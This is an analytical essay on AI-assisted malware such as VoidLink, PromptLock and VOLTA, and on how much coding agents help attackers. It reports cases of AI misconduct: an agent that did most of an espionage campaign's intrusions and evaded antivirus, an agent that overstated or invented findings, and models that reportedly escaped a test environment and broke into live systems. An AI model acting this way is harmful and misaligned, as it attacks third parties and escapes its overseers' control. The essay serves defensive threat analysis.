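ESET updated its announcement on 3 September but kept the claim that PromptLock was the first known AI-powered ransomware. That may be right if a laboratory prototype counts as ransomware. PromptLock wasn't the first malicious program to use a model in this way, though. Raz and colleagues mention BlackMamba, an earlier prototype that, while running, had a model write code to record a victim's keystrokes.

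### Three roles for AI

These cases are hard to compare because AI can do at least three jobs in an attack. It can write malware beforehand, as it did for VoidLink and the British ransomware seller. Malware can call a model while it runs, as PromptLock did. Or an AI agent can carry out the attack, deciding which machines to examine and trying the passwords it finds.

These differences affect how an attack can be stopped. The coding agent's work is finished by the time VoidLink reaches a server, so cutting off the developer's access to the agent wouldn't protect that server. A company can stop PromptLock from producing new scripts by blocking its connection to the model. When an agent runs the attack through a commercial service, the model's provider may notice and close the account.

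Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an attack of this last kind, which Anthropic detected in mid-September and attributed to a group working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

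People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from studying a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an exploit, and the human operator took two to ten minutes to review and approve the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching a database and sorting the data it took, and the operator needed no more than 20 minutes. At its busiest, the operation made several requests a second, far more than a person could type.

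The AI was less reliable than these figures suggest. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or treating public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. They relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source security tools rather than new malware. The campaign is therefore almost the opposite of VoidLink, because it involved little new software and an AI agent did most of the attack.

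AI can play more than one role in a single case. In August Anthropic had also reported a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money, sometimes more than $500,000, to keep it private. The agent searched networks and helped decide how much to demand, but it also wrote new software and disguised an existing tool to get past antivirus protection. PromptLock is also hard to classify because its model chose which files to attack as well as writing the scripts.

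| Case | AI wrote malware beforehand | Malware called AI as it ran | AI carried out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec | Probably some of it | Not reported | Not reported |
| British ransomware seller | Apparently nearly all of it | Not reported | Not reported |
| Russian-speaking developer | Much of it | Not reported | Not reported |
| PromptLock | No, researchers built it | Yes | Only in laboratory tests |
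| Extortion of 17 organisations | Some tools | Not reported | Much of it, with a person directing |
| November espionage campaign | Little new malware | Not reported | Most of it |
| VoidLink | Most of it | Not reported | No sign of it |

Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* blurs this distinction by calling the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported "a similar situation". Both cases involve a coding agent and a suspected connection to China, but the VoidLink developer used the agent to build malware, while the espionage group used one to break into networks. A reader could easily conclude that an AI had operated VoidLink inside victims' systems, which nobody has reported.

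Check Point didn't make that mistake, but its wording may have encouraged it. Check Point wrote in its research report that VoidLink was "not a fully AI-orchestrated attack", and told customers it was "not a fully autonomous AI-run attack". "Not fully" could suggest that AI ran part of an attack, but Check Point had seen no attack, and Cisco Talos later saw no sign of AI in the intrusions it linked to VoidLink. By March, Check Point Research was distinguishing more clearly between AI as a development aid, with VoidLink as an example, and AI that takes part in live operations.

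Check Point's January report also said more broadly that the clearest evidence of "AI-driven activity" had until then come largely from less sophisticated operations, and that such activity had not meaningfully increased the risk. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described a well-resourced state group using AI to break into important organisations, which counts against Check Point's statement. The statement is reasonable if it covers only writing malware, but Check Point didn't limit it that way.

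### The problem of the lucky leak

VoidLink may be the first documented case mainly because its developer was careless. Without the open server, the public would probably still have little more than Sysdig's estimate and the first account from Check Point Research, which didn't mention AI, and nobody could confidently call VoidLink the first of its kind. Another AI-built framework from a more careful developer could have passed for human work months earlier.

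The earlier cases also came to light in haphazard ways. Anthropic could see its own customers' activity, but not what people do with other companies' models. The New York researchers came forward, and FunkSec's members advertised their use of AI. A skilled developer who uses a model that nobody monitors, protects the server and doesn't boast would not appear in any of these records. Analysts would have only the finished program to examine. IBM's researchers were in that position with Slopoly, a later malicious script that they judged to be AI-written from features such as its many comments.

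Check Point agrees with much of this. Check Point Research ended its January report by calling its view of the developer's work a "rare glimpse" and asking how many other sophisticated frameworks had been built with AI's help without leaving evidence. The objection refutes the popular claim that nobody had built advanced malware with AI before November 2025, but not Check Point's claim, which was always about documented cases.

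The same uncertainty is not evidence that many such frameworks already existed, and nobody has identified an earlier one. Any unknown predecessor was probably only months older than VoidLink, because ordinary programmers didn't begin moving to coding agents in large numbers until 2025.

A modest version of the claim is defensible. When Check Point published its report, VoidLink was the first publicly known case in which a developer's own files showed that AI had written most of an advanced malware framework. Without a published line count, "most" is safer than "almost entirely". The claim also relies on treating the developer's files as stronger evidence than Anthropic's observations of its own users. If the two are equally good evidence, whether VoidLink was first depends on how much more advanced it was than a ransomware kit that someone in Britain was selling for $800.

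## What does VoidLink show about AI's help to lone attackers?

VoidLink is good evidence that an AI agent can save a skilled malware developer a lot of time. It is much weaker evidence that AI lets beginners build advanced malware, though some security companies have drawn that conclusion from it. Both claims are about uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI than without it.

Uplift can mean that a skilled person works faster, which would lead to more malware from people who were already dangerous. It can also mean that an unskilled person manages something that used to be out of reach, which would add to the number of attackers. Suppose an experienced malware developer needs twelve months to write a framework alone and three months with an agent. The agent has made this person four times as fast. A speedup can't be calculated for a beginner who would never have finished alone,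 so it makes more sense to count how many beginners succeed. If 2 in 100 can build a working framework without AI and 20 in 100 can with it, AI has brought the task within reach of 18 more people.

Both calculations need a comparison, and VoidLink doesn't have one. Nobody knows how long its developer would have taken without the agent, and the 30-week schedule isn't a usable baseline because a model generated it. Nobody knows how many other people tried to build something similar and gave up. Security companies rarely report on abandoned projects, so the public would hear about VoidLink even if 999 similar attempts had failed.

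The case is still better evidence of how AI helps skilled people than of how it helps beginners, because Check Point's researchers think the developer knew a good deal about Linux and malware. Their evidence for this is indirect, though. If the developer understood cloud attacks but couldn't write kernel code, the AI agent would have provided new abilities as well as speed.

### One developer and an imaginary team

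Check Point argues that AI lets one capable developer match a team. In March, Check Point Research called the results "indistinguishable from professional team-based engineering" and credited the developer's deep security knowledge and disciplined use of the agent.

The claim has some basis, since Check Point's researchers mistook VoidLink for the work of a larger group. But Sysdig examined the malware and thought one skilled developer using AI was the most likely author. A good team might also have noticed the mismatched command numbers, or tested the broken privilege plugin before including it. No team has built the same framework, so VoidLink can't be compared with a team's version.

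The claim also compares a developer who has an agent with a team that doesn't. Criminal groups and intelligence agencies can use agents too, and five people with agents may still produce far more than one. A lone developer may now match what a team could do a few years ago but still be well behind current teams.

Check Point Research also concluded that AI-assisted malware development had "reached operational maturity". One framework is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially since Check Point found in the same publication that most people on criminal forums used much cruder methods.

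### Does AI lower the skill needed?

Elastic Security Labs thinks VoidLink shows that people with moderate Linux knowledge can now produce kernel rootkits by going back and forth with a model. Writing one used to require years of kernel programming. These people understand what a rootkit should do but couldn't write one themselves. They aren't complete beginners, since they can set up test machines, notice that a supposedly hidden connection still appears, and explain the failure to the model.

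The ten or so attempts to hide connections from ss fit this description, but an expert might also have needed that many, since Elastic says the problem has long troubled rootkit authors. Elastic's files make its conclusion plausible, but they don't show what the developer knew beforehand, so Elastic goes too far when it says the analyses "demonstrate" that conclusion.

Downing reached a similar conclusion for Ontinue from weaker evidence, inferring from the leftover debugging messages that nobody had supervised the agent closely. But experts can also be hasty, and an expert may leave more of the work to an agent because they know which parts need checking.

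The most sceptical view comes from Expel, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks. *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) draws on an April interview with Expel's Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017. Hutchins tried to write malware with AI, both using his own expertise and posing as a beginner. As a beginner, he mostly got malware that didn't work. He found that moderately skilled attackers would get programs built from very common techniques, which antivirus products are most likely to catch. As an expert, he could work a little faster but found no new techniques.

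Scholes calls this "a lower floor, not a higher ceiling". More people can do more things with few resources, but the best attackers haven't gained fundamentally new abilities. VoidLink fits the claim about the best attackers, since Rath saw no new techniques in it. It fits less well with the claim that experts work only a little faster, because even a skilled developer would normally need much longer than a week or two to write tens of thousands of lines of code.

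The article leaves out which models Hutchins used, how many programs he tried to write and whether he used a coding agent. Having an expert play a beginner is also an imperfect test, because Hutchins might have given up sooner than a determined beginner or guided the model without meaning to.

Hutchins also points out that attackers infected millions of machines long before AI, so a shortage of malware never held them back. That's true of common malware, but frameworks with several kernel rootkits are much rarer, and making them easier to build could matter even if the total number of infections stayed the same.

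Expel's argument about detection holds up fairly well. Malware still has to read files, steal passwords and contact a server, whoever wrote it, so products that watch for those actions don't need to recognise the code. VoidLink's rootkits try to hide such actions, but a hand-written rootkit would do the same.

The article is also out of date in saying that language models can't reason or plan, and that a complete attack therefore still needs human direction. In August, Cisco Talos described an incident in which OpenAI's models, during an authorised test, escaped their test environment, combined real software flaws and broke into live systems without human direction.

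### Evidence from attackers' own logs

That description appears in Cisco Talos' *keep going bro youve got this* (2026), which has better evidence of how much AI helps attackers than VoidLink does. Coding agents often save a log of the user's requests on their computer, and Talos collected many of these logs from people who had misused AI. It could read what they had asked for, whereas only fragments of the VoidLink developer's conversation survive. Talos concluded that a person's existing skill largely determines what AI adds.

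One person who seemed to know little about programming had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic, and apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The basic software worked, but the person depended on the model for every repair. Another person, whom Talos rated as a junior-to-intermediate security tester, had a model write and run a password-guessing program. The log shows about 1.9 million attempted passwords and no successful login.

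At the other extreme was Hephaestus, a toolkit whose AI agents can carry out an attack without human action, from first studying the target to gaining long-term access. According to Cisco Talos, its operators ran several campaigns over months and broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

The case most like VoidLink may be a less dramatic one, in which someone who knew a lot about running bulk email but not much about programming used AI as the main developer of a platform that could handle tens of millions of addresses. The platform broke constantly, and the model spent much of its time fixing faults it had introduced. A feature that proves where an email came from failed for the whole recorded period. But the owner knew enough about email to notice when the delivery figures made no sense, and kept telling the model to investigate. The VoidLink developer may have had the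 same mix of abilities, knowing enough about Linux attacks to judge the results but needing help with some of the programming.

These logs don't measure uplift either, because nobody repeated the work without AI. The logs also come from people careless enough to leave them where researchers could find them, and Talos picked its examples to show a wide range. The logs do suggest that "skilled" and "unskilled" are too crude as labels, because a person can be expert in one part of a project and a beginner in another.

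### Criminal forums in early 2026

Check Point's survey of criminal forums covers January and February 2026, just after the VoidLink reports. Most users still made unstructured requests for malware instead of writing specifications for an agent. Many also wanted to run models on their own computers, which would keep their work private and prevent account closures.

Check Point Research found that forum users were disappointed with AI models they ran locally. Users put the cost of a good private model at $5,000 to $50,000, with three to twelve months of training, and said that such models "hallucinate a lot" without heavy investment. A seller of attack tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive" and that commercial models were still useful. In tests published with a legitimate security tool, commercial models consistently wrote exploit code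 that compiled, while code from local models was often broken. Code can compile and still not work, so the tests are better evidence of the gap between the models than of how useful either type was to an attacker.

Check Point doesn't say how many forums or posts it examined, so "most" is its researchers' impression. Newer downloadable models may also have narrowed the gap since then. Still, the survey is some evidence against the idea that AI had already made advanced malware easy for beginners. The VoidLink developer used a commercial product that many forum users could presumably have bought. If access to an agent were enough to build malware like VoidLink, the forums should have contained more signs of similar work, although the most capable users probably don't discuss theirs there.

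### Assuming AI by default

Check Point Research advises analysts in its key findings that AI-assisted development "should be considered a possibility from the outset". In a later passage, it goes further and says they should make it their "default working assumption", even when they see no sign of it.

The milder version is sensible. It would have helped Check Point in January, because an analyst who considers that AI may have been used will be slower to conclude that a large program came from a large team.

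The stronger version could cause the opposite mistake. An analyst who assumes that AI wrote a program may attribute it to one person when a team wrote it by hand. And if companies count every new program as AI-assisted until someone proves otherwise, their figures for AI-assisted malware will be meaningless. It would be better to record the use of AI as unknown and judge an attacker's resources from other evidence, such as how many people seem to be operating the malware and how many intrusions they can manage at once.

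### Writing malware is only part of an attack

VoidLink's developer probably worked alone, but nobody has shown that this person attacked anyone. The only known users are a group that Cisco Talos calls UAT-9921, and Talos found that they didn't seem to use AI tools during or after their break-ins. Talos could have missed some uses, since asking a chatbot for advice leaves no trace on the victim's server. But if Talos is right, AI helped only with building the tool.

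A coding agent can help a lone attacker only so much, because writing malware is just part of an operation. Suppose an operation takes one person ten months, with six spent writing malware and four spent finding victims, breaking in and sorting through stolen data. An agent that writes malware six times as fast cuts the first part to one month, so the whole operation takes five months, half as long as before. Even if the agent wrote the malware instantly, the operation would still take four months unless AI also helped with the intrusion.

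In February Cisco Talos forecast that AI agents would write tools for intruders during an attack, partly because VoidLink's server compiles plugins on demand. For example, an intruder might find a database that none of the available plugins can read. The implant would request a suitable tool from the C2 server, and an AI agent connected to the server would study the problem, write a plugin and send it back while the intruder carried on exploring. The agent might also prepare an exploit for a known flaw in one of the victim's internal websites. Talos thought that adding such an agent to VoidLink shouldn't be complicated.

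The agent would also have to write a tool that works on a system it can't freely test, which is harder than compiling a plugin. A faulty tool might crash the database and alert its owner. If agents can write such tools reliably, then, as Talos expected, defenders will have less time to react and will face tools that no security company has seen before.

It also expected that AI agents would soon explore networks before a person got involved. Anthropic had already described something close to this in its November 2025 report on an espionage campaign, although people approved the important steps in that campaign. Hephaestus needed even less human involvement. The forecast of tools made on demand is harder to confirm, and nobody appears to have reported a version of VoidLink that can make them.

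In October, Raghuprasad reported that NIK C2, a control framework with built-in AI, was already in use outside the laboratory. *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, an episode of the podcast Beers with Talos, discusses an implant that uses AI models to make its decisions. According to the episode's description, however, finding out whether such malware works takes much more investigation than finding AI inside it.

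### AI-built malware since January 2026

Most of the AI-written malware that security companies have described since January is much simpler than VoidLink. One early case was Arkanix, a data-stealing program that its developer advertised in late 2025 and shut down two months later. ThaiCERT's *Arkanix Stealer Malware Found Leveraging LLMs to Develop Code and Upgrade Features* (2026) summarises Kaspersky's finding that AI may have helped to write it. The developer ran Arkanix as a small business, with a control page and a Discord server for its users.

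*Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes a script that the security company Huntress recovered from an intrusion on 3 June. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials and used the script to list the users and computers on a company's Windows network. The script's title described it as "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which sounds like the end of a long exchange with a chatbot. The script tried five ways to find the network's main server, one of which contained an example server name that the attacker had forgotten to replace. It also made an attractive report of what it had collected, for no obvious reason.

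Huntress says that AI didn't fundamentally change this intrusion, which otherwise followed a familiar pattern. But in its conclusion, it warns more dramatically that AI lets unsophisticated attackers create "highly capable, evasive tooling". The script is a poor example of that, since Huntress calls it noisy and says it did nothing to hide its activity.

In July, Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, also reported that a group it calls Armored Likho was attacking government agencies and electricity companies in Russia, Brazil and Kazakhstan. Kaspersky thinks AI wrote the small programs that fetch and start the group's main malware, a data stealer called BusySnake, because their code has long comments and emojis. It doesn't say that AI wrote BusySnake itself. Headlines such as SC Media's *Armored Likho APT leverages AI-generated malware and BusySnake Stealer* (2026) are accurate, but a hurried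 reader could easily think AI wrote the whole toolkit. Skilled groups may often use AI like this, for simple parts they need to replace frequently.

VOLTA is a different case because it uses AI after the theft. *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes how this Windows malware steals passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, then sends a profile of the victim to a commercial AI model, which ranks the victim's valuables by how much money a criminal could make from them. According to The Hacker News' *New VOLTA Infostealer Uses Claude, Gemini, and Kimi AI to Rank Victims* (2026), its author seems to build a separate copy for each customer or to sell a kit for doing so. Talos points out that if VOLTA is for sale, customers of any skill level could receive these rankings.

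Beginners can benefit from AI even if they can't build malware with it themselves. An expert could use an agent to write a malware framework faster, add a control page with menus, and sell it to people who couldn't have written it. Criminals sold ready-made malware long before AI, but cheaper development could make more of it available at lower prices. VoidLink's control page would suit this kind of business, though nobody has reported seeing VoidLink for sale.

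| Case | Reported | What AI did | Compared with VoidLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkanix | February | Probably helped to write it | A data stealer with a control page |
| Script from the June intrusion | July | Apparently wrote all of it | One script for one task |
| Armored Likho's loaders | July | Apparently wrote them | Small programs that start the main malware |
| Hephaestus | August | Carried out attacks | A system for running attacks, not an implant with rootkits |
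| VOLTA | October | Ranked the stolen data | A data stealer that calls AI models |

None of these cases has both strong evidence that AI wrote most of the code and anything like VoidLink's rootkits and plugins. NIK C2 is closer to VoidLink in type, but a framework can have AI built in without being complex or AI-written. In November, Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security told Zorz that she hadn't yet knowingly analysed fully AI-written malware in her current job, and gave VoidLink as an example of such malware. She is only one specialist and works mainly on advertising fraud, where she has seen campaigns grow from tens of fake apps to hundreds.

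These cases aren't a complete survey of 2026. The exploit that Google's researchers linked to AI in May was also a script. Threat reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could contain a closer match to VoidLink, because these companies can see how people misuse their models before any malware reaches a security company. Researchers are also looking harder, so any rise in reported cases may partly reflect more searching. For example, Fetterman (2026), in *Introducing CAIRN*, released a toolkit for finding malware that uses AI, and that project led to the discovery of VOLTA.

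### Stronger agents

The models available to attackers have improved a great deal since the VoidLink developer used TRAE SOLO in November 2025. Cisco's *Shields up* says AI companies began restricting access to their most advanced models in early 2026 because of security risks. Cisco tested two of them, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and changed its expectations of future attackers as a result. In the logs that Cisco Talos studied, advanced users were already pushing models "to create sophisticated and complex outputs".

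Neither finding measures how much faster someone could build VoidLink today. Check Point could test this by giving the leaked specifications to a current agent and recording the time taken, the number of human corrections and the faults in the code. It could then compare these with the results of its January experiment. A second test could start with a one-page idea and use people with different levels of Linux knowledge. This would come much closer to measuring both kinds of uplift. The results would be sensitive, and the researchers would probably have to keep the code private.

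Until someone does this, VoidLink is best treated as a minimum estimate of how much AI can help a lone attacker. It shows roughly what a capable developer could do with an ordinary commercial agent in late 2025, and a similar developer could probably do more now. The same may not be true of a beginner. Better agents should help beginners because they need less correction, but a beginner still has to recognise when a rootkit that seems to work is hiding the wrong thing.
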